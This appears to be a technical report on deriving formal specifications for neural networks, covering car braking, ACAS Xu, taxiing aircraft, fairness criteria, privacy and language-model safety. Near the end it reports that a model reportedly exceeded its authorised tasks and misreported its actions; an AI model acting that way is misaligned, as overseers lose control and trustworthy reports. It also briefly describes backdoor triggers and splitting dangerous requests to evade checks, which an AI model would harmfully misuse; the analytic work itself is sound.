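Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. A network f estimates the distance from camera images, and the car starts braking when the estimate falls to 50 m. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m. The brakes respond after half a second, in which the car covers another 10 m. The car must therefore give the braking command while the obstacle is still 43.3 m away, which puts this obligation on the network:

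for every image x of an obstacle 43.3 m away, f(x) ≤ 50

At that point the network may overestimate the distance by at most 6.7 m. The obligation depends on the rest of the car and on the road:

| Situation | Distance needed to stop | Largest allowed overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43.3 m | 6.7 m |
| The network sees only ten images per second, so the car moves 2 m between them | 43.3 m | 4.7 m |
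| The car brakes at an estimate of 60 m | 43.3 m | 16.7 m |
| The car drives at 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 36.7 m |
| The road is wet, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² | 60 m | None, since even a perfect estimate leads to a crash |

Unlike the radius of a norm ball, the 6.7 m has a physical meaning, and an engineer can question each number used to derive it. The requirement is still only a partial specification, because a network that always outputs 0 m satisfies it even though the car would never drive off.

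The derivation also supplies only half of a specification, the output condition f(x) ≤ 50, which comes from physics. The input condition is "every image of an obstacle at that distance". That includes images of a pedestrian in dark clothes and of a fallen tree in fog, and physics gives no way to write this condition in terms of pixels.

### A controller that reads two numbers

This problem doesn't arise when the network's inputs are measurements. Daggitt and colleagues verified a controller for a car driving in a crosswind. The controller takes only the car's current and previous sensor readings, x and y, and returns a change in sideways speed, c. The road is 6 units wide, so the car's position must stay between −3 and 3. In each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and each reading is off by at most 0.25.

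If neither the wind nor the steering changed, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as it did in the last one. With p as the current position, q as the previous one and w as the change in wind, the next position is therefore

2p − q + c + w

This must lie between −3 and 3. The wind can use up 1 of those 3 units. The controller has readings instead of true positions, which can add an error of 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. That leaves 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25, so the car stays on the road if

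|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the edges of the road plus the sensor error. Daggitt and colleagues' proof about the car rests on this condition. Every number in it comes from the road, the wind or the sensor, and the input region is a box because of the physics.

### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

ACAS Xu also reads a handful of measurements, but each of the ten properties in *Reluplex* concerns a single answer by a single network. In flight, the system gives new advice every second and switches between its 45 networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the requirement that the system exists to meet, which is that two aircraft at the same altitude never come within 500 feet of each other. They worked backwards from the collisions:

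1. Divide all possible collisions into cells by position, speed, heading and last piece of advice. Their first attempt used about 1.27 million cells.
2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep the ones where they really give the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the trail reaches a state more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. Such a trail is a route to a collision.

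Bak and Tran round each state to a grid before passing it to the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the method works for networks of any size or type. A safety proof holds only for the system with rounding, but they replayed the collisions they found on the original system.

They made the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The search still found collisions in the original system within a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft, and the system orders a turn immediately but too late. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back.

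A third collision happens after the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" when the intruder's direction passes from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause. The two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a local robustness check, which covers only a small norm ball around one input, would never compare them.

Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, it found about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude and about one in every 14 batches when they started at different altitudes. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

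These results show how little the single-answer properties establish about keeping aircraft apart. A collision takes a whole sequence of advice, and different advice at any of several steps could prevent it. Anybody who wants a property of single answers has to decide at which step the network should have acted, and the requirement to keep aircraft apart doesn't determine that by itself. The results don't contradict the proofs in *Reluplex*, since property 3 and the others still hold for the networks that passed. They also don't show that the system is worse than nothing, because its designers judge it by how much it lowers the overall risk of collision.

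### Which estimates keep an aircraft on the taxiway?

For a taxiing aircraft, researchers have automatically computed the conditions that whole sequences of a network's outputs must meet. Boeing is developing an experimental system that follows the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates position and heading from camera images, as in the taxiing system that Katz, Corso and colleagues studied. An industrial partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the correct heading.

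Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the camera and the network out of the analysis. They first check that the controller and the aircraft meet the requirement when every estimate is perfect. Then they add an error state for each violation and work backwards, marking every state from which the network could no longer prevent the error. The remaining model describes all sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. They call this the weakest assumption because it rules out only unsafe sequences. A network satisfies it if and only if the whole system is safe.

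*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such an assumption, using a small model of the same aircraft. The model has five positions and three headings, and the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right. Suppose the aircraft is far to the left and pointing left. Going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning left breaks the heading limit, so only a right turn is safe. The controller turns right for 5 of the 15 possible estimates, so those 5 are safe. One of them, "slightly left and pointing straight", is wrong about both position and heading. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, all 15 estimates are safe for the next step.

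The study also measured TaxiNet's accuracy on 11,108 labelled images, so accuracy can be compared with safety. The figures below use the model's assumption that errors in position and heading are independent.

| True state | Both estimates correct | Estimate leads to a safe command |
|---|---|---|
| Far left, pointing left | 24% | 98.3% |
| On the centre line, pointing right | 43% | 90.5% |

The first state is more dangerous and the network is less accurate there, but its mistakes in that state mostly do no harm. The problem in the second state is that TaxiNet classified the aircraft as pointing left in 211 of the 1,972 images where it was pointing right. Engineers going by accuracy alone would have started with the first state, although the second needed attention first.

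The closed-loop study then replaces the camera and the network with these measured error rates and computes the probability of breaking a requirement. If the system starts on the centre line, the published rates imply about a 1% chance of breaking the heading limit within two steps. A run-time guard lowers this probability by rejecting images when values inside the network match known patterns of error. About 82% of images pass the guard, and the system gives up only after ten rejections in a row. If the images were independent, that would happen about once in 30 million tries. In practice it would happen more often, because fog that spoils one image will spoil the next.

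Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the assumption that the distribution never changes. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, then tests whether its guarantee still holds in a new environment.

Nobody has proved that TaxiNet satisfies its weakest assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call that check infeasible because it would need a mathematical model of the camera and the weather as well as the network. They use the assumption as a run-time monitor instead. The true position isn't available at run time, so they compute a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. This version also blocks some sequences of estimates that would have been safe.

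### Perception contracts

A weakest assumption takes no account of how the actual network behaves, whereas with a perception contract, researchers start from the network's measured errors and check whether the system can tolerate them. Hsieh, Li and colleagues developed the forerunner of this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022) because they expected fully formal verification of perception models to remain difficult. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues constructed contracts for an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. They report that the contracts also fitted new images collected while the systems were running.

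Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a rule M that gives a set of allowed estimates M(s) for each true state s. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in every permitted environment, the network's estimate in state s lies in M(s).
- *Correctness*: the system meets its requirement whichever estimates from M(s) it receives.

A wider M makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Suppose tests show that the braking car's network is always within 10% of the true distance in daylight. At 43.3 m its highest estimate is 47.7 m, which is below 50 m, so the contract is correct. If the error at dusk can reach 20%, the highest estimate is 52 m and the contract fails. The engineer can then exclude dusk from the permitted conditions or make the car brake earlier.

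Li and colleagues automate this kind of refinement. Their algorithm samples states and environments, runs the network on the resulting images, and fits a centre and a radius for M(s) so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside. If the contract is too wide to prove the requirement, the algorithm narrows the set of states or environments and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample. They found conditions under which they could prove the requirement both for an aircraft landing by camera from 2,300 metres out and for a drone flying through a series of gates. They also found violations for the landing system, and name a low sun as a condition that can make vision-based control unsafe.

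The permitted inputs are now all images that the camera could take in certain states and conditions, so nobody has to describe them in pixels, but conformance becomes a statistical claim. The algorithm uses n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples to get the measured share within ε of the true share with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 34,500 samples.

This formula is valid only if the contract was fixed before the sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. An engineer would need fresh samples for the guarantee to hold, just as a network tuned on its test images needs new images for a fair test. Even with a valid 99% guarantee, a landing that uses 1,000 estimates would have ten outside the contract on average, and the safety proof doesn't cover what happens after them.

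Li and colleagues say the landing system's perception software is well beyond what neural network verifiers can handle. Their method therefore derives a meaningful property for the network and tests it by sampling instead. A more recent paper, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), uses contracts in reverse to work out which true states are compatible with an estimate. For the braking car in daylight, an estimate of 50 m means the obstacle is between 45.5 m and 55.6 m away, and a cautious controller can act on the lower figure.

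### Properties from control theory

Control engineers have long used conditions on a single step to prove statements about an unlimited future. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of a machine. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum that friction will bring to rest. If V always falls, the machine settles at the target. For a region in which V is below some limit c, the condition is

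for every state x other than the target with V(x) < c, V(next(x)) < V(x)

Here next(x) is the state one step later, which depends on the controller and the physics. An engineer can join the controller, a model of the physics and V into one network and give a verifier an ordinary query about its output.

Safety certificates use the same idea to keep a machine out of danger. For the braking car, with distance d and speed v, one certificate is

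h(d, v) = d − v²/12

If we ignore the half-second delay, the car has room to stop whenever h ≥ 0. For h to be a certificate, no state with h ≥ 0 can be a crash, and every such state must be followed by another with h ≥ 0. Full braking keeps h constant, while coasting lowers it by v metres every second. To meet the second condition, the controller must therefore brake fully once h reaches zero, whatever the speed.

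VNN-COMP includes both kinds of problem. In the cersyve benchmark, the certificate h is itself a trained network, but this doesn't lead to the regress that arises with specification oracles, because nobody has to trust the certificate. The two conditions refer to the physical constraint and the model of the machine, so any certificate that passes the check guarantees safety, however its developers obtained it.

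The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, covers a simulated drone with six state variables. Verifiers must prove its stability on randomly chosen rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, so verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. The proof therefore applies to the imitation, and extending it to the real drone would require a bound on the difference between the two.

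Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, combine the two approaches. They require V to remain a Lyapunov function for every estimate the contract allows the controller to receive, and then search for the lighting and weather conditions in which this requirement can be met. The search gives part of the operational design domain, which engineers otherwise define by judgement.

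### Aviation practice

The aerospace company Collins Aerospace contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark so that researchers would have a realistic example from aviation. Its three networks predict the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from recent sensor readings, which helps airlines repair parts only when necessary. Collins checks three types of property:

| Type | What the verifier must prove | Inputs it covers |
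|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The prediction stays stable when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% | Around random test points |
| Monotonicity | The prediction moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20% | Around random test points |
| If-then | The prediction lies in an expected range | Given ranges of inputs |

These properties closely resemble the three that dominate the field. Collins proposed them to assess whether a trained model is correct and robust, as part of showing that it has no unintended functions. The benchmark's description doesn't derive them from a requirement on the aircraft, such as the largest error in predicted remaining life that a maintenance schedule could tolerate. Deriving them that way would require modeling how the part wears out and how mechanics respond to the prediction.

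Collins also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a report about formal methods for machine learning, published in April 2023. EASA had published its first usable guidance in 2021, for "level 1" applications, which assist a person, and extended it in 2024 to systems that share tasks with people. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group in 2019 to write an industry standard for machine learning in aviation. Păsăreanu and colleagues see a gap in how certification measures the risk of a learned component, and suggest that failure probabilities like those for the taxiing aircraft could help fill it.

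### Where derivation works

All the successful examples have a requirement about physical quantities, a known controller that turns the network's output into movement, and equations for that movement. They also have few variables, which keeps a grid like Bak and Tran's small enough to search. A junction with ten pedestrians, each with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, adds 40 variables. Analyzing it also requires a model of how pedestrians react to the car, and nobody has equations for that as reliable as those for braking.

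When a network takes images as input, its required outputs can be derived from the safety of the whole system, but the images to which the requirement applies must be specified with generators, samples or monitors. When a network only classifies photographs and is not part of a larger system, there is no system-level safety requirement from which to derive its properties. CIFAR-10, for example, involves no controller and no quantity that a wrong label would push past a limit.

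## Which properties do people want that have no agreed formal definition?

A neural network that assesses loan applications doesn't control a machine, so nobody can derive its requirements from an accident it must avoid, such as a collision. People still want it to treat applicants fairly, protect their records and do nothing its designers didn't intend.

Three questions sort wanted properties like these into four groups:

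1. Could two people who agree on every fact about a network still disagree about whether it has the property? If so, the meaning is disputed.
2. If not, does the property contain a term that nobody can write as a formula? Then engineers need a proxy, such as labelled examples or a learned judge.
3. If not, does the check finish quickly on networks of a useful size? The answer separates cheap properties from costly ones.

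| Property | Group | What decides the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness in a small ball | Defined, cheap | One run of the network, few undecided units |
| Input-output bound for a small controller | Defined, cheap | A few inputs with physical units |
| Monotonicity over the whole input range | Defined, costly | Two runs to compare, unless the designer builds it in |
| Global robustness | Defined, costly | Two runs, anywhere in the input space |
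| Same decision when only a protected attribute changes | Defined, costly | Two runs, anywhere in the input space |
| Equal approval rates for two groups | Defined, costly | Probabilities added up over a whole population |
| Same answer after a rotation | Defined, costly | A formula for the new image exists, but it contains curves |
| Same answer after any change that preserves meaning | Proxy | Only people can tell whether the meaning changed |
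| Correct recognition | Proxy | People's labels define the right answer |
| Calibrated confidence | Proxy | The formula refers to the right answer |
| Absence of unintended behaviour | Proxy | Nobody has a full list of what the designers intended |
| Fairness | Disputed | People accept different criteria, and some of these conflict |
| Privacy | Disputed | People disagree about which uses of data violate it |
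| Harmless answers from a chatbot | Disputed | People disagree about what is harmful |

Calibrated confidence is a borderline case, because its definition fits on one line. A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs on which it reports confidence p, a share p of its answers are right:

Pr(the answer is right | conf(f(x)) = p) = p, for every p

A verifier can compute a network's confidence but has no formula for whether an answer is right, so engineers measure calibration by comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled examples. A network that is 90% confident on each of 1,000 test images but gets 850 right is overconfident. Calibration is also a weak requirement by itself, because a network that calls every image a cat with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a test set where cats are one of ten equally common classes.

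### The 2018 catalogue

Seshia, Desai and colleagues catalogued properties in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) because they had found surprisingly little writing on the subject. Some entries concern test coverage, networks with memory or the code that trains a network. The others can be compared with later proofs.

| Entry in the catalogue | What researchers have since verified |
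|---|---|
| Local robustness | The standard check, now routine on image classifiers |
| Global robustness | Much smaller networks than for local robustness |
| Input-output relations | All ten ACAS Xu properties settled, properties 1 to 4 on dozens of networks each and the other six on one network each |
| Semantic invariance | Rotations and smooth lighting changes by formula, other changes through learned models |
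| Monotonicity | Small networks, and networks that designers train or build to have it |
| Fairness | Mostly small networks, with only a protected attribute changing |
| System-level safety | ACAS Xu with rounded inputs at some speeds; camera systems partly by sampling |
| Similar scenes give similar outputs | A taxiing aircraft, on images from a learned generator |

In the last and most ambitious entry, Seshia and colleagues wanted to define similarity on descriptions of a scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and to assume a rendering function R that turns a description into an image. In the taxiing study, a generative network serves as R.

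They also wrote that a formal specification of human-like perception is "very hard, if not impossible", and nobody has produced one since. They were more optimistic about properties that compare two runs, which they thought were, in theory, not much harder to verify than ordinary ones. Such properties have been harder to verify in practice. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) gave a general-purpose solver the plain two-copy fairness query for 25 small networks, and it settled only one of them within 30 hours.

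The catalogue covers fairness, which it describes as still evolving, with many competing formulations. It has no entries for privacy, calibration or unintended behaviour.

### Individual fairness and group fairness

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar outcomes. In the version that verifiers check, two people are similar if they are identical except for a protected attribute such as race or sex:

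for all x and x′, if x and x′ differ only in protected attributes, then f(x) = f(x′)

This is the dependency fairness that Boetius and Leue encoded. Biswas and Rajan also check a stricter version, in which every other attribute i may differ by a small amount εᵢ. They give the example of two people whose ages differ by five years.

A network can satisfy the stricter version only if age makes no difference to its decisions. A 30-year-old of one race must get the same answer as an otherwise identical 35-year-old of another race, who must get the same answer as a 40-year-old of the first race, and so on up the age range. If the lender also allows small differences in income and savings, the network must give everybody the same decision, for the same reason that strict global robustness would force it to.

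Group fairness compares averages. Demographic parity, in its exact form, is

Pr(f(x) = approve | group a) = Pr(f(x) = approve | group b)

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) lists three other common criteria, which also take account of what applicants would do with the loan:

- *Equality of opportunity*: applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups.
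- *Predictive equality*: applicants who would not repay have the same chance of approval in both groups.
- *Equalized odds*: both of these conditions hold.

A network can satisfy one kind of fairness and badly fail another. Suppose a lender has two equally busy branches, each with as many male as female applicants. It approves all the men and none of the women at one branch, and does the reverse at the other. Half of each sex is approved, so demographic parity holds exactly, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

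### Why the group criteria conflict

Suppose a share r of a group would repay. The lender approves a share t of those who would repay and a share u of those who would not. The group's approval rate is then

r·t + (1 − r)·u

Equalized odds requires t and u to be the same in both groups. If the groups' repayment shares are r₁ and r₂, their approval rates differ by

(r₁ − r₂)·(t − u)

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that the same holds for people who wouldn't. If the groups repay at different rates, a lender can satisfy both criteria only by approving people who would repay no more often than people who wouldn't, which makes its decisions useless for predicting repayment.

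For example, take 100 applicants from each group, with t = 90% and u = 20%:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved and would not repay | 4 | 10 |
| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 94.7% | 81.8% |

Equalized odds holds, but the ratio of the approval rates is 0.72, below the common minimum of 0.8. To approve 76 people in group b as well, the lender would need 21 more, but only five of the people it rejected there would repay, so at least 16 of the new loans would not be repaid.

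The last row shows another conflict. A lender might want approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to default. If it still approves 45 of the people in group b who would repay, it can then approve only two or three of the 50 who wouldn't. That is about 5%, compared with 20% in group a, so predictive equality fails.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) say that fairness notions are sometimes incompatible with each other and call for careful trade-offs. A faster verifier would not resolve these conflicts, because they are mathematical.

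Three of the four criteria also depend on who would repay, and lenders learn this only about people who received loans. If past loan officers judged one group too harshly, the training labels may contain the same mistake. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) examines this by changing selected training labels and studying how that affects the network's prediction for a particular person, which is a different test from changing a protected attribute in the input.

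### What verifiers have proved about fairness

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, a tool that certifies individual fairness. In the paper's introductory example, a bank denies credit to people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everybody else. Libra works out which inputs lead to each decision, then removes age from the description of those inputs. Denials then cover all amounts above 10,000, and approvals cover every amount. The two ranges overlap above 10,000, so age affects the decision for those amounts.

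The team tested Libra on German credit data that they had first made fair by copying one age group's records so that age never affected the outcome. They then created a biased version by giving bad credit ratings to people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000. For requests above that amount, age affected the decisions of networks trained on the biased data in a median of 23.4% of the input space, compared with 6.7% for networks trained on the fair data. The fair data contained no unfair pairs, so training itself had introduced the 6.7%, which is a good reason to check the network as well as the data.

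These credit networks had only 20 hidden units. On census data, with a limit of 13 hours per run, Libra covered at most 61% of the input space for a network with 80 hidden units and 24% for one with 320. For a network with 1,280, it couldn't finish half the space in time.

Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, splits the input space into pieces and removes units that stay off throughout a piece. They tested it on 25 networks with 10 to 318 units. Fairify reached an answer for 19 within half an hour and for three more when allowed an hour, and it found unfair pairs in all 22. A yes-or-no answer hides large differences between networks. Two credit networks with 23 and 24 units both failed with sex as the protected attribute, but one had an unfair pair in 195 of 201 pieces and the other in only two. The network with 195 was more accurate, at 75% against 71%.

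In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) report the share of people for whom the decision provably doesn't depend on the protected attribute. Their method uses interval bounds instead of an exact solver, and it often finished in seconds where Fairify ran out of time. They also ran the robustness verifier α,β-CROWN on a network containing two copies of the original, and it found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness.

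The newest results prove fairness for one real record at a time. *NNV3* (2026) reports proofs for 87% to 89% of the census records it checked, at under a second each, when only the sensitive attribute changes. The share falls as the other attributes vary more, and the paper leaves group fairness to future work. So far, exact bounds on group fairness over a population exist only for networks as small as those Boetius and colleagues checked.

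### Attributes that stand in for others

Suppose the lender's network receives two further inputs, the applicant's group and a district z, which is 0 or 1. It ignores the group and computes

s(x1, x2) − z

An applicant with income 1 and savings 0.5 scores 1.5 in district 0 and gets the loan. In district 1, the same applicant scores 0.5 and doesn't get it. Suppose 90% of group a live in district 0 and 90% of group b in district 1. Among applicants with this income and these savings, the lender approves 90% of group a and 10% of group b.

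A verifier will prove a network individually fair for every possible applicant if changing only the group input never changes the score. Such a network can still use other inputs as proxies for the group. Urban and colleagues give the real-world example of a credit network that uses a postal code in place of race or a first name in place of gender.

One suggestion is to let the user choose which inputs count as sensitive. If the lender adds the district to the list, the verifier finds a counterexample at once. But the lender may argue that house prices in a district affect the risk of a loan. Income is also correlated with group membership, and a network that couldn't use anything correlated with group membership would have little left to base decisions on. The verifier checks the network against the list it is given, but people disagree about which inputs belong on the list.

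Counterfactual fairness, another type in Seshia and colleagues' catalogue, replaces the list with a causal model. It requires that a person would get the same decision had their protected attribute been different, which may also change other attributes. If, in the causal model, members of group b live in district 1 because of past housing discrimination, changing the group also changes the district, and the network fails. If district is a free choice in the model, the network passes. Data on applicants alone will often fit both models.

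### Privacy

Privacy has one widely used formal definition, differential privacy, but it applies to the training procedure. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of networks that training could produce. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr(train(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(train(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding one person's record makes any result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 8, it can make a result almost 3,000 times more likely, so the guarantee means little unless the developer states ε.

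A neural network verifier cannot check this condition, because it receives only the finished network. The loan network's nine weights and constants could have come from a private training procedure or from one that leaks. Engineers therefore establish the property with a mathematical argument about the training algorithm.

Vidal and Ferry use "privacy" more broadly, to mean protecting sensitive information that a system uses or reveals, including through its predictions. A network trained with differential privacy might still infer an illness from a new applicant's spending. Whether that violates the applicant's privacy depends on which uses of data are acceptable, which ε does not measure.

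### Unintended behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small sticker on a traffic sign, that makes a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. If engineers know the trigger, they can write the requirement down:

for every x, f(x with the trigger) = f(x)

A definition of robustness to stickers should not cover every possible sticker, because some should change the network's answer, such as one that turns a 30 into an 80. Verification that assumes exact arithmetic can miss a backdoor. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that nobody can detect without accounting for rounding errors.

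Whether a behaviour is "unintended" also depends on what the designers intended, so we cannot determine it from the weights alone. The loan network rejects people with large savings and no income. This report has treated that as a fault, but a lender might have decided that such people don't need loans. Urban and colleagues state the same limitation for Libra, which finds where age changes a decision but does not determine whether the bank intended that. In their study of data on reoffending, they counted the effect of earlier offences on the risk score as intended.

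### When a formula may not be the right tool

One could argue that researchers need not formally define a concept that people still disagree about. Adopting a formula too early settles the disagreement by accident, and a company can then advertise a network as "provably fair" even though it uses people's district as a proxy for their group.

For group fairness, testing is a strong alternative to proof. The criteria concern averages, so sampling can estimate them directly for a network of any size. With 5,000 real applicants from each group and approval rates near 50%, the estimated gap between the rates has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A proof would need a model of the population, which someone would have to estimate from similar records anyway.

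Individual cases suit human review. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who wanted a hundred examples of a severe problem to persuade colleagues to fix it. Verifiers can supply such examples as pairs of people without an agreed definition of fairness, though reviewers have to filter out implausible pairs, such as the two 89-year-olds in the Fairify paper who work 59 hours a week.

Vidal and Ferry add that many models often reach nearly the same accuracy in different ways. A lender can compare these models on several criteria and choose one without defining a perfectly fair network. If one of them is small enough to read, a person can find a weight like the −2 on savings by reading it.

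These replies work better for choosing a network than for holding a lender to account. Reviewers disagree and see only a few cases. Without a written criterion, the lender in the example above could also wait for the results, then report that it treats equally reliable applicants equally and omit that it approved 76 people from one group and 55 from the other. An auditor can prevent this by naming the criteria in advance and asking for all the figures. This requires formulas, but nobody has to agree that any one of them defines fairness.

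## Why do safety requirements for language models resist formal specification?

Even if people agreed on which chatbot answers are harmful, they would not have a formula for harm. A language model is a network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot writes its answer by choosing one token at a time. Two requirements illustrate the difficulties. The model must not help with a dangerous request, and it must stay within the scope its user has authorised.

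In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. OpenAI could test for this behaviour and decide that it happened too often, but proving its absence would require a formal definition of "authorised".

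### Writing down "do not help with a dangerous request"

The requirement seems to fit the usual pattern of an input condition and an output condition:

for every prompt x, if x is dangerous, then f(x) does not help with x

Nobody has a formula for computing whether text is "dangerous" or would "help" someone. A learned classifier could take the place of a formula, as a stop-sign recogniser did for images, but text causes problems for this approach that photographs don't.

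Local robustness relies on small regions in which people would give every image the same label. Text has no comparable region. Replacing "wine" with "water" in "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" makes it a different medical question. "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" have almost no words in common, yet they call for the same answer. The set of texts that differ from a question by at most one word therefore includes questions that need a different answer and misses many that need the same one.

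Checking every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. About a million of them differ from a given 20-token question in exactly one token, and a computer could check those one by one, but about 475 billion differ in exactly two. Most of these texts are gibberish, so someone would also have to define which ones are valid.

The right answer can also depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. A nurse and a poisoner might type the same question about the lethal dose of a medicine. If the nurse should get an answer and the poisoner shouldn't, no condition on the text alone can be correct for both. A developer can write down one policy for everyone who sends that text, but it has to balance the risk of refusing nurses against the risk of helping poisoners. The requirement "do not help with a dangerous request" doesn't determine how to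 weigh those risks.

A person can also split a dangerous request into ten questions that look harmless on their own. Treating the whole conversation as x solves this only if the judge can recognise the questions' combined purpose. If the person asks each question from a different account, no single x contains the whole request.

Developers write safety rules for language models in prose, with words like "harmful" and "reasonable". People or other models apply these rules to examples, and two careful readers can reach different conclusions about the same example. An engineer who wants to prove that a model follows a rule has to replace it with a narrower formal property.

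### Boxes around sentence vectors

One replacement keeps the box and moves it to a space in which distance has something to do with meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, worked on two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and recognising medical questions. They chose the first partly because new laws require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Their method turns each question into a verifier query:

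1. Take a question from the data set, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variants of it by swapping letters, deleting or reordering words, and asking a language model to rephrase it.
3. Turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers with an encoder, a language model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
5. Ask a verifier whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right class.

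The last step is the same kind of query as checking a box of incomes and savings for the loan network, but with 30 inputs instead of two. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units.

The box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and a question and its two variants lay at (0.2, 0.5), (0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.4 to 0.6, so it includes the corner (0.3, 0.6), where there is no sentence. The three points lie on a diagonal line, and a box with its sides parallel to that line would have no width. Casadio and colleagues rotate the space in a similar way to get tighter boxes.

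They also tried plain boxes of a fixed radius around each question. The table gives the share of boxes that the verifier ERAN proved and the share of generated variants that fell into any box, proved or not.

| Boxes | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
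| Radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Drawn around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

With the smallest radius, the medical boxes are 97.86% verified but contain only 10 of 11,209 variants, so a paper that reported only the verified percentage would describe a guarantee about almost no sentences. Boxes drawn around variants have a higher verified percentage and contain more variants than boxes of radius 0.05, although the two types have similar volumes for the robot questions. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved more of them, reaching 11.69% for the robot questions and 61.57% for the medical ones.

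Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifier against the worst points in each box and discarded variants whose vectors were too far from the original. This raised the share of boxes proved to 21.89% for robot questions and 73.47% for medical ones. The proved boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the variants, respectively.

The 70.6% is less impressive than it looks because the medical variants in this count appear to come from the same 989 questions as the boxes, and each box is built to enclose variants of its own question. A proved box would therefore contain most of its own variants, which would explain why the two medical percentages are so close. Questions typed by strangers would be a harder test.

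Training also made the robot-question classifier flag more questions. It caught 98.9% of the test questions about being a robot, up from 91.3%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.1%. That may be acceptable when missing a question breaks the law and a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary disclosure.

### The embedding gap

A proof about a box of vectors covers the classifier, while the requirement is about sentences. Casadio and colleagues call the discrepancy the embedding gap. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same problem for any network inside a larger program. Let H be the task as people understand it, for example deciding whether a question asks about being a robot. The program approximates it with

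u(f(e(sentence))) ≈ H(sentence)

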